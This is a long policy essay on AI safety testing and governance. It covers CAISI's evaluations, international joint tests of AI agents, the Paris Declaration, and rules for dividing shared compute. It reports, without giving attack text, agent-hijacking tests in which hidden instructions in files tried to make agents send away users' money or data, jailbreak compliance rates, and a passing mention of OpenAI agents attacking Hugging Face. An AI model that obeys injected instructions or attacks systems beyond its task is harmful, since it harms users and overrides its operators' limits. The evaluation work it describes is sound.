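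**Infrastructure** is the shared equipment and software for running tests. Companies could pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which maintains common AI benchmarks. Shared tools are meant to make results from different evaluators comparable. Without them, the model that succeeds in 8% of attempts with one evaluator might succeed in only 4% with another that allows it less time, and the developer could publish the lower figure. Keeping the tools separate from the specifications lets companies fund the test network without gaining influence over the 5% limit.

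**Evaluation** means carrying out the tests and judging the results. Nguyen and colleagues would give this job to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. They suggest pairing RAND, which has experience with classified research, with a civil rights organisation such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. They want to avoid the conflict of interest in credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, so a strict agency risked losing customers to a lenient one.

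The separation can't be complete, because whoever builds the tools influences what evaluators can measure. Companies could still withhold a model from an evaluator they don't pay. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore put several years of funding and access to models, including internal ones, into the same agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. A small group with security clearances would use government intelligence to improve the tests but would not write them. Allied governments would have reserved seats, because Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the EU or Japan would otherwise accept an American body's standards.

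This advice doesn't fit OpenAI's plan very well. CAISI would write the standards, run the mandatory tests and certify outside assessors. Public funding would reduce the companies' influence over the standards, but the government of the day would still have a great deal of influence over the standards, the tests and the certification.

### Safety and national advantage

CAISI's history makes that a practical concern. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it and changed its emphasis. It would be industry's main contact in government for testing and would evaluate risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It would also assess foreign rivals' systems, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, and help to ensure American dominance of international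 AI standards. A foreign regulator could share the first two aims but would have good reason to be wary of the others, particularly if CAISI then offered it a standard to adopt.

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, served both kinds of aim. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on nineteen benchmarks. On software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using the American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied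 with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Outsiders can check some of CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and researchers with enough hardware can run the same models on the public benchmarks. They can't fully repeat the tests that CAISI built privately with universities and other federal agencies. The comparison favoured the American side in some respects. Most of the American models were closed services whose developers could add protections around them, whereas people can run DeepSeek's models without such protections. CAISI also checked for only one government's propaganda.

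The work can reasonably be defended. The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and party positions, and the jailbreaking result would matter as much to a hospital in Brazil as to one in Texas. CAISI also finds faults in American products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two unknown vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could combine with another technique to take over a user's session about half the time. But OpenAI announced these flaws itself, after fixing them within one business day, while the Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance. An agency can test both countries' models equally well and still give a misleading picture if it treats their failures so differently in public.

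CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders now have even less information to judge it by. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but even a better-funded CAISI would be a poor basis for other countries' decisions if outsiders couldn't examine its findings.

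Aviation regulators learned the risk of relying on one country's agency in March 2019, when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia, killing 346 people in total. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on the 12th, but the FAA waited until the 13th. European regulators then did their own review before allowing it to fly again. They had the engineers to do this and could keep the aircraft out of their airspace in the meantime. Few governments have enough specialists to do the same for a frontier model. Britain has enough, but even it lost early access to American models when Washington blocked it.

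## The case for several bodies and no single centre

If the FAA had been the world's only aviation authority, no other regulator could have grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did or insisted on a second review afterwards. Supporters of having several AI evaluators want the same protection. A model that passed one evaluator's tests could still fail another's, and no single organisation would have the final say on whether it was safe.

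A central body is also an obvious target for lobbying. Cihon, Maas and Kemp argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that centralisation can make capture easier, because a company that wants lenient rules has only one organisation to win over. They cite corporate influence on the World Health Organization (WHO) during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. That example is disputed. Some of the WHO's advisers had worked for drug companies, but a committee of outside experts reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the organisation's decisions. Cihon and colleagues also see a risk of capture in having many bodies, since a powerful company, unlike a small charity, can send people to every meeting.

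A central body would also concentrate power, and could do a lot of damage even if it were honest. If one organisation decided which models developers could release, or who could use a shared pool of chips, it could ruin a company by refusing it. A government with enough influence over that organisation could use it against foreign rivals or domestic critics, who would have nowhere else to apply. A strong centre wouldn't necessarily restrain the strongest state either. Cihon and colleagues note that the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization all had American support and may simply have given American power an institutional form.

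A single body could also lock in a poor standard early. Hassabis expects safety tests to need revising about every three months, which would be unworkable if dozens of states had to agree each time. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took ninety-one months to negotiate a 38% cut. Institutions can be just as slow to reform themselves, as the International Labour Organization was when it tried to change its rule-making in the 1990s.

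### What a centre does better

Cihon and colleagues don't conclude that AI should have no centre. Separate bodies can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly thirty years to fix this. Two AI bodies could conflict in a similar way if one required developers to publish their test methods and the other required them to keep those methods secret.

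Several bodies also cost more than one. Each needs its own specialists, who are scarce, and a poor country may not be able to send delegates to all of their meetings.

Having several bodies also allows "forum shopping", in which a party takes an issue to whichever body suits it best. Rich countries resisted a UN trade body's attempts to address intellectual property and moved the issue first to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines won a ban the same way, by leaving a stalled negotiation and starting another. Whether forum shopping helps depends on who is able to move and what they want.

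Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed centre could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse, because it would obstruct better efforts and its public failure could discredit later ones. They suggest expiry dates, regular renegotiation and powers that members add one at a time. These precautions are sensible, although an expiry date also gives a reluctant member a convenient moment to leave. In 2020 they advised watching whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, coordinated, and filled gaps without being told to.

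### Ostrom's field studies

The best-known evidence that overlapping bodies can manage something together comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases in which people who shared a resource, such as a pasture or a fishery, had made and enforced their own rules, some of them for centuries. Many economists had assumed that the users would ruin such a resource unless the state took control or someone owned it privately.

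In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They hardly needed inspectors, because the fisher whose turn it was would be there to see anyone who took the spot.

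Ostrom's study of groundwater near Los Angeles is closer to AI governance because several organisations were involved. Cities and companies were pumping so much water from the West Basin that seawater was seeping in. They formed an association to gather the facts, negotiated limits on pumping and had a court make those limits binding. A state agency monitored the pumping, and a new public district paid to refill the basin. No single organisation ran the whole system, an arrangement Ostrom called "polycentric", meaning that it had several centres of decision-making.

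She had seen something similar in her earlier work on American police. Small and medium-sized departments generally served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large departments served similar ones, but crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. Applied to AI, this would suggest centralising only part of the work, with many evaluators sharing one registry of incidents.

However, the comparison is weaker on the points that matter most, monitoring and who bears the harm. Ostrom's successful groups could usually watch each other easily, and they expected to go on living together. Frontier developers are few enough to negotiate like the fishers of Alanya, but they can't see one another's training runs. Villagers who ruined their own pasture also bore most of the damage themselves, whereas a dangerous model could harm millions of people who had no part in making the rules. A bargain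 that suited every developer might therefore still be a bad one. Ostrom also described failures, including fisheries elsewhere in Turkey where the users never managed to agree.

Cihon and colleagues cite her later argument that polycentric systems can start work at several scales and learn from each other's experiments. But they doubt that AI bodies will organise themselves this well, because a few great powers can choose between forums and a few suppliers hold most of the computing power and expertise.

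### When a second evaluator helps

Cihon and colleagues write that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. That is true, but it is less reassuring if the parts could fail for the same reasons.

Suppose an evaluator has a 0.2 chance of missing a dangerous capability. If three evaluators make independent mistakes, the chance that all three miss it is $0.2^3 = 0.008$, or one in 125. Now suppose they use the same method, and there is a probability $q$ that this method can't reveal the capability at all. When it can, each evaluator still misses it with probability $r$, independently of the others. To keep each evaluator's overall chance of a miss at 0.2, we need

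$$q + (1-q)r = 0.2$$

and the chance that all $n$ evaluators miss is

$$q + (1-q)r^n$$

| Chance that the shared method is blind ($q$) | One evaluator misses | All three miss | All ten miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | about 0.0000001 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

With a blind spot of 0.10, three evaluators only halve the risk, and adding seven more barely reduces it further. A different method would reduce the risk far more than another evaluator using the same one.

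The rule for handling disagreement between evaluators matters as much. The figure of 0.008 holds only if one alarm is enough to stop a release. If each evaluator also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, three independent ones would wrongly stop a harmless model about 14% of the time. Developers would probably press for a majority rule, under which the chance of letting a dangerous model through rises to 0.104. If a developer needs only one pass and can try each evaluator in turn, the chance is $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$. That is more than twice the risk with a single evaluator, so several bodies are safer only if a developer can't choose which result counts.

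### Ten governments' evaluators

The closest thing to a polycentric system in AI safety testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The department attributed the change to the members' renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name also drops the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes.

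The United States plays a smaller role in the network than it did, but it hasn't left. It helped to lead the first joint test in 2024. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) doesn't list it among the participants in the second test, and it is also missing from the participants in the third. Yet the third test used software that CAISI had written, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the members' agreed principles under the network's new name. One critic's description of the network as "increasingly nominal" therefore seems a little harsh.

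Those principles are fairly basic. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had not settled whether every evaluation should begin with a theory of how the model could cause harm, or how much evaluators should reveal about dangerous abilities.

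### What the joint tests found

The first exercise gives a fairly good reason to have more than one evaluator. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. On a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute scored it at 96.4% and Singapore's at 89.9%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes compared their code and found differences in how their software read the answers and in the maximum answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If Singapore had been the only evaluator, it might never have noticed the mistake.

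Three national institutes got different scores for the same model on a reading test, though none had made a mistake. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the American team gave the model detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions. On a scale that combines accuracy and completeness, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. Scores on a hacking test could differ in the same way. A rule restricting every model that scored above 80 would then apply in Washington but not in London, even if both institutes reported honestly.

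The second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents instead of conversation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests by nine members. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking.

In Singapore's tests, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked directly for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data. The larger, closed model handled about 46% of the tasks safely on average, and the smaller, open one about 23%. No language was consistently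 the safest.

Native speakers found that, in Farsi, the agents often began a harmful task and then failed to finish it because they couldn't use the translated tools. Pass rates alone would not have shown this, and a single evaluator working mainly in English could easily have mistaken the incompetence for caution. The Canadian team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

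Two AI models also judged the agents' behaviour in the exercise. Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Both were generally too lenient, although they were stricter than the humans in Mandarin. A second AI judge therefore does little to catch the first one's errors, and ten institutes that all relied on such judges would tend to miss the same things.

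In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. On about half of the 79 easier tasks, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A single attempt could therefore give the wrong impression by chance, and repeating the test helps with this kind of error.

Seah and colleagues also report that files were missing or wrong in some of the simulated computers, a problem that repeating the tests would not have helped with. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The scores may therefore understate what these two models could do, although a more capable model might have worked around the faults. The institutes had deliberately used the same set-up, so agreement between their results would not have been evidence that it worked. They found the faults by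 reading records of what the agents had done.

### The guide of July 2026

The members finished their first joint guide in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul that UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can mark. It tells them to define the ability they want to measure, check that a test measures it, and avoid tests so easy that all strong models score about the same. It also tells them to compare the software's marks with human marks on a sample of answers.

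When comparing models, the guide distinguishes between marking answers and obtaining them. Evaluators should always mark answers in the same way. But to find out the most each model can do, they may need to give different models different instructions, because a weak result could just mean that the instructions didn't suit the model. Institutes could therefore share a marking scheme and still search for dangerous abilities in their own ways. This would make their results comparable without leading every institute to miss the same abilities.

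The guide leaves out much of what a frontier safety evaluation needs. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, or experiments on whether it helps people do something dangerous. It also doesn't explain how to design new tests or interpret results. An evaluator could follow it and learn little about the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The members chose a narrow subject partly because new evaluators are likely to start there, and they plan to cover agents next.

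### What the network can't do

NAAIMES can't order a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. Some members have their own powers. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine developers that break the rules. But other members don't gain those powers by belonging to the network. The first joint test and the hacking tests used open models, which was convenient but didn't show whether the developer of a closed model would give the institutes access before release.

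The network can't make up for a member's lost access either. When the US government blocked early access for UK AISI, Britain could not use its role as coordinator to get it back. Most members depend on the same few American companies, so one US government decision could leave several supposedly separate evaluators without a model at the same time. Members can also skip a joint test, as the Americans did, and they have no common rule on what a government must do if an institute finds something alarming.

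### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 gives NAAIMES a larger role but no new powers. Its signatories, which do not include the United States or China, acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to the text published by the Dutch government, their common evaluation framework would focus on hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that act outside human control. The network would also help make methods and results available to countries in different regions.

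The declaration's public repository would be most valuable to countries that can't afford to develop tests themselves. But if everyone took their testing tools from it, they would all share the faults in those tools. If the repository published test questions, developers could also train their models on them, deliberately or not, and the models would then do better on the test than in real use. NAAIMES's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The repository could publish methods and results while each institute kept some questions private.

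The signatories also agreed to share early warnings of serious incidents and to classify them in compatible ways. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, including across borders. These measures could work without a central authority. A protected whistleblower might also learn of a problem that outside evaluators lacked the access to find.

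CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks force is fair. The French presidency's communiqué on the Paris text gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. CeSIA had made a similar complaint about the New Delhi summit declaration earlier in the year, where its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* counted the word "voluntary" fifteen times.

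Stanciuc also points out that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Suppose all ten institutes agree that a model can break into a well-defended network in 8% of attempts. One government might consider that acceptable and another might want to stop the release, and each could act on its view without breaching the declaration. With a common evaluation framework, they would at least know that they disagreed about whether the risk was acceptable and not about the measurement. To protect people in the second country from a model released in the first, they would also need to agree on a limit and on what to do when a model exceeds it.

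## How shared compute is divided among members with different aims

The members of a compute pool need an allocation rule that sets how much compute each of them receives. Agreeing on one is hard because their aims may differ a lot. A university group that studies how models work might want a few hundred chips all year, while a company might want every chip for three months to train one model.

Equal shares are the simplest rule. If four members own 100,000 chips, each gets 25,000 of them, or the whole cluster for a quarter of the year. Small members tend to like this, but the member that paid most gets no more machine time than the others.

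If computing time is divided by contribution, a member that supplied 40% of the pool gets 40% of the time. This gives members a reason to contribute, but a country that joined because it couldn't afford its own machines won't get much. The members also have to agree on how to value contributions such as land, electricity or second-hand chips.

Many telescopes and scientific supercomputers allocate time by peer review instead. Researchers propose projects, outside experts rank them, and the best projects get time regardless of who funded the facility. A country with few strong research groups could therefore pay for years and get very little time. Applicants also have to tell the reviewers what they plan to do, which is awkward for a company if the reviewers work for its rivals. Reviewers can't easily rank a safety experiment against a commercial training run when the members disagree about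 which matters more. The members could avoid that comparison by first reserving part of the pool for each purpose, much as the Centre for Future Generations would reserve a quarter of its laboratory's spending for fundamental research.

Finally, a pool can give credits for unused time. A member that doesn't need its machines for a while lets others use them and earns a claim on extra time later. Under the other rules, time that a member doesn't need this month can go to waste. Credits are meant to prevent that without asking anyone to give time away.

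### Dividing processors and memory together

Jobs need several resources at once, in different proportions. A member with plenty of processors but too little memory may have to leave some processors idle. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed a rule for dividing resources in this situation. For each member, the pool's manager calculates what fraction of the pool's total supply of each resource goes to that member's jobs. The largest of these fractions is the member's dominant share, and the resource it refers to is the member's dominant resource. The rule gives every member the same dominant share and makes that share as large as possible.

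Suppose a pool has 9 units of processors and 18 of memory. Each of member A's jobs needs 1 unit of processors and 4 of memory, and each of B's needs 3 and 1. One of A's jobs takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource. One of B's takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so processors are B's. If A runs $y$ jobs and B runs $z$, the rule looks for the largest $y$ and $z$ that satisfy

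$$y + 3z \le 9, \qquad 4y + z \le 18, \qquad \frac{2y}{9} = \frac{z}{3}$$

The equation on the right gives $z = 2y/3$. Substituting this into the processor limit gives $3y \le 9$, so A runs 3 jobs and B runs 2. A receives 3 units of processors and 12 of memory, and B receives 6 and 2. Each receives two-thirds of the total supply of the resource it needs most. Four units of memory stay idle because no processors are left.

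An equal split would have given each member 4.5 units of processors and 9 of memory, enough for A to run 2.25 jobs and B to run 1.5. Both run a third more jobs under dominant resource fairness because each gives up some of the resource it needs less.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, set out four properties of the rule:

- **Sharing incentives:** each member does at least as well as it would with an equal slice of everything.
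- **Envy-freeness:** no member would rather have another's allocation.
- **Pareto efficiency:** nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse.
- **Strategy-proofness:** no member can gain by misreporting what its jobs need.

Other rules that look fair lack some of these properties. Talk slides by Ghodsi and colleagues consider equalising the sum of each user's shares of the resources. Suppose a cluster has 70 units of processors and 70 of memory. Each of one user's tasks needs 2 units of both, and each of a second user's tasks needs 1 unit of processors and 2 of memory. Under this rule, the first user gets 43% of each resource and would do better by leaving with half the cluster.

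Ghodsi and colleagues also consider a market, in which each user starts with an equal share of every resource and trades. In the pool of 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory, trading would let user B run about 1.6 jobs. If B falsely claimed that each job needed 2 GB of memory instead of 1, it could run 1.8. Real users also game allocation rules. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the target.

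Parkes and colleagues extend the rule to members that contributed different amounts. If A supplied two-thirds of both resources and B one-third, A's dominant share must be twice B's. A would then run about 4.15 jobs and B about 1.38, compared with 3 and 1 on their own machines, so each gains 38%. The extended rule keeps the four properties, and no group of members can misreport in a way that benefits all of them.

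The proofs assume that jobs use resources in fixed proportions and that a member can run any fraction of a job. The second assumption fits frontier model training poorly, because half a training run doesn't produce half a useful model. Suppose four members each need 60,000 of a pool's 100,000 chips. Only one can train at a time, and giving each 25,000 chips helps none of them. Parkes and colleagues prove that when jobs must be whole, no rule can combine Pareto efficiency, strategy-proofness and sharing incentives. They propose a rule that gives up strategy-proofness, so members would have to check each other's claims about what they need.

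Fair division can also reduce the total amount of work a pool does. Suppose one member needs only processors, another needs only memory, and 98 need both equally. Each member's success is measured by the fraction of its dominant resource that it can use. The highest possible total across members is 2, which the pool reaches by giving all the processors to the first member and all the memory to the second. Dominant resource fairness gives each member 1/99 of its dominant resource, for a total of about 1.01. This is a worst case, but Parkes and colleagues show that any rule with sharing incentives, envy-freeness or strategy-proofness can do roughly as badly. A pool meant to produce as much research as possible might reasonably accept some unfairness.

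### Demand that rises and falls

A developer may need thousands of chips while it trains a model and far fewer while it studies the results. Demand also varies widely on existing computer clusters. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) examined records from Google and the data company Snowflake and found that, for 40–70% of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average.

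Under the Karma rule, the pool guarantees each member part of its fair share. A member that needs less than its guarantee donates the rest and earns a credit for every donated unit that another member borrows. Members also receive some credits automatically, to compensate them for the part of their share that the pool doesn't guarantee. Borrowing a unit uses up one credit. If members want to borrow more than is available, the one with the most credits goes first.

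Vuppalapati and colleagues give an example in which three members share 6 units in each of five periods. Each member has a fair share of 2 units per period and needs 10 in total. Member C needs 1 unit in the first period, none in the next two, and the other 9 in the last two. If the pool divides its units each period without considering past allocations, A receives 10 units in total and C only 5. Under Karma, C enters the fourth period with 11 credits, while A and B have 6 and 7. C therefore gets 4 units in that period and 3 in the next, and all three members receive 8 units in total.

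Under Karma, a member can't increase the total useful compute it receives by asking for more than it needs. It can gain up to 50% by asking for less than it needs, but only if it knows everyone's future demand. If it guesses wrong in a pool of ten, it might receive a sixth of what it would have received by reporting its true need. The proofs cover a version of Karma with a single resource and no guaranteed share, and they assume members never run out of credits.

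Karma can leave users with less than they would have had from their own machines, which is a problem for a voluntary pool. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, found that this happened to about 36% of users in a simulation of 50 users over 500 periods, with demands taken from Google's records for May 2011. The worst-off user typically lost only about 4%, but a government might find even that hard to defend at home.

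The proposed alternative, LendRecoup, gives lenders priority until they have recovered what they lent. Suppose three members each supply one unit per period. Two want 2 units in every period, while the third wants none for two periods and then 6. Dividing the pool afresh each period gives the third member 1 unit in total and the others 4 each. LendRecoup gives the third member the whole pool in the last period, so everyone finishes with 3. No user in the simulation did worse than they would have alone.

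| Rule | Leaves nothing idle that a member needs | Honesty always pays | No member worse off than alone | Repays lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members keep their own machines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, since nobody lends |
| Fresh division each period | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Karma, with less than the full share guaranteed | Yes | No | No | No |
| LendRecoup | Yes | Only within a single period | Yes | Yes |

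Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats members alike can keep all resources in use, compensate members who lend, and always reward honesty at the same time. In their example, a member gains half a unit by pretending to need nothing in the first period, which builds up credit.

Credits also need time to work. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), an experimental study of a version in which people bid their credits, describes such systems as suited to allocations that recur frequently with no end in sight. A pool for small experiments might fit that description, but a pool for frontier training probably wouldn't, because a developer might train one very large model a year on chips that become outdated within a few years. A member that lent chip-hours in 2026 might not consider the same number in 2028 fair repayment, especially if the borrower had used the loan to overtake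 it.

### Members that care who is ahead

These theorems measure success by how much work a member gets done, but rivals also care how much the others get done. Suppose a leader has 60 usable units of compute and a follower has 40. Pooling their machines raises the total from 100 to 120, because each can use time that the other would have left idle. If they divide the total in proportion to what each contributed, the leader gets 72 and the follower gets 48, so both gain and the leader keeps its lead. If they divide it equally, each gets 60, so the leader gains nothing and loses its lead.

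A simple model shows how much room this leaves for agreement. Let each member value its own units minus $\lambda$ times its rival's, where a higher $\lambda$ means that it cares more about relative position. If the leader receives $x$ units and the follower $120 - x$, both prefer the pool to working alone, or are at least indifferent, when

$$\frac{60 + 80\lambda}{1 + \lambda} \le x \le \frac{80 + 60\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

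With $\lambda = 0$, the leader can receive anything from 60 to 80 units. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the range shrinks to about 67–73, and with $\lambda = 1$, only a split of 70 and 50 works. Above 1, no split works, even though the pool still creates 20 extra units. Dividing the compute in proportion to contributions fails once $\lambda$ exceeds two-thirds, because the follower then minds the leader's extra 12 units more than it values its own extra 8.

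For safety research that everyone publishes, $\lambda$ could be negative, because each member benefits from the other's work. With $\lambda = -0.25$, the range widens to about 53–87, and the leader would accept equal shares. Members might therefore agree to split a safety research cluster equally but reject equal shares for training commercial models.

Rivalry also weakens the guarantees about honesty, because Vuppalapati and colleagues assume that users don't lie simply to hurt others. Suppose a pool has 120 units and divides them afresh each month, with two members entitled to 60 each. The leader needs 40 this month and the follower could use 80. If the leader truthfully asks for 40, the follower gets everything it needs. If the leader asks for 60, it loses nothing and its rival gets 20 fewer units. Under Karma the false request would use up credits, but a leader with plenty of them might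 spend them in the month its rival planned a large training run. The manager couldn't detect this just by checking whether the chips were busy, as the search company's users showed.

### EuroHPC: paying for a share of the machine

EuroHPC, the European joint supercomputing body, divides computing time using both members' contributions and peer review. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) established it until the end of 2033. Its public members are the EU and more than thirty participating states. The European Commission holds half the votes on its governing board and the states hold the other half, so neither side can pass a decision alone. In decisions about buying and running supercomputers, the states' votes broadly follow their contributions.

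The EU also gets a share of each EuroHPC supercomputer's time in proportion to what it paid, and the host country and its partners divide the rest according to their own contributions. EuroHPC distributes most of the EU's share through calls for proposals.

If the EU pays for half of a supercomputer with a million hours to allocate, and three states pay for the other half in the ratio 6:3:1, the states receive 300,000, 150,000 and 50,000 hours. If reviewers then award a fifth of the EU's hours to researchers from the smallest contributor, those researchers get another 100,000 hours, which brings their total to three times what their country paid for directly. The largest contributor might not object, because its 300,000 hours are safe whatever the reviewers decide. This seems a good compromise for research, but the formula shows only what each state is entitled to. Judging the results would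 require comparing each state's payments with the hours its researchers actually used, and public figures for that are hard to find.

A 2024 amendment added the AI Factories for start-ups and researchers, and EuroHPC had chosen nineteen of them by October 2025. Another amendment, in force since 20 January 2026, allows EuroHPC to support much larger "AI Gigafactories", according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). The text the European Parliament approved in December 2025 defines a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors (European Parliament, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*, 2025).

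The gigafactories could cause more disputes about access than a scientific supercomputer, because companies will invest in them too. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) explains that the EU can own a share of the computing time and redistribute it to European start-ups. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), researchers, public bodies, start-ups and industry from across the member states could use the machines "under specific access conditions". A company might therefore help pay for a gigafactory and then see a competitor train its model there using the EU's share of the time. Fixed shares would protect the company's own time, but it might still object to helping a competitor catch up.

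### ITER and the demand for work at home

Members of a joint project may also care where it spends their money. ITER, the fusion experiment under construction in southern France, has seven members. The EU, as host, bears 45.6% of the construction costs, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States bear 9.1% each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Every member receives all the scientific results.

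ITER's members deliver about nine-tenths of their contributions as components, systems and buildings instead of money. The ITER Organization says this prepares each member's industry for the next generation of fusion reactors. That aim is sensible for each member, but it means that factories on different continents make parts that have to fit together. For example, European and South Korean manufacturers have both built sections of the same vacuum vessel.

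ITER also divides responsibility between its members and its central organisation. Each member has a domestic agency, with its own staff, that procures the member's parts, and the central organisation has to assemble them. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* reported that a review found trust between the central organisation and these agencies "is still not deep", although the project's performance had improved substantially.

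One late part can delay everyone. If seven members each have an independent 90% chance of delivering on time, the chance that all seven do so is about 48%. The US Department of Energy's *US Participation in the ITER Project* (2016) expressed concern that members would miss the schedule because of past delays and expected funding limits. Three years later, late deliveries of critical parts were threatening the 2025 target for starting the machine, according to the ITER Organization's *2019 ITER Financial Report*.

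When members contribute parts instead of money, the full cost is also hard to establish. ITER credits members for what they supply in its own unit of account, but the real cost depends on each member's own manufacturing prices. The European Commission puts the 2001 construction estimate at about €5.9 billion in 2008 prices, including a European share of €2.7 billion. According to the ITER Organization, the EU later estimated its own contribution at €6.6 billion. Each member had promised to supply its parts whatever they cost, so it can't pass its overruns to the others. However, a member that is short of money can still deliver late.

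It is uncertain how much of the trouble came from dividing the work. ITER was originally due to start operating in 2018, and The Fusion Report's *Is ITER Even Relevant Anymore?* puts completion at 2039 under the latest plan. It attributes the delay mainly to optimistic planning, underestimated manufacturing risks and changes to the order of assembly, and also mentions defective parts, the pandemic and scrutiny from the French nuclear regulator. A single buyer would have faced many of these problems too. Dividing the work probably made them harder to solve, but there is no good estimate of the extra cost.

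A compute pool should suffer less from late deliveries. Chips of the same model are interchangeable, so if one batch doesn't arrive, the cluster is smaller but still works. Members' demand for domestic work could do more damage by splitting the cluster. If ten members each insisted on hosting a tenth of 100,000 chips, the pool would have ten sites of 10,000, and a large training run would have to pass data between them over long distances. If members contributed equipment and the pool counted every chip equally, they would also be tempted to send their oldest chips. Cash contributions and open bidding would avoid both problems, though some governments might then contribute less.

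### Rivals on the same machines

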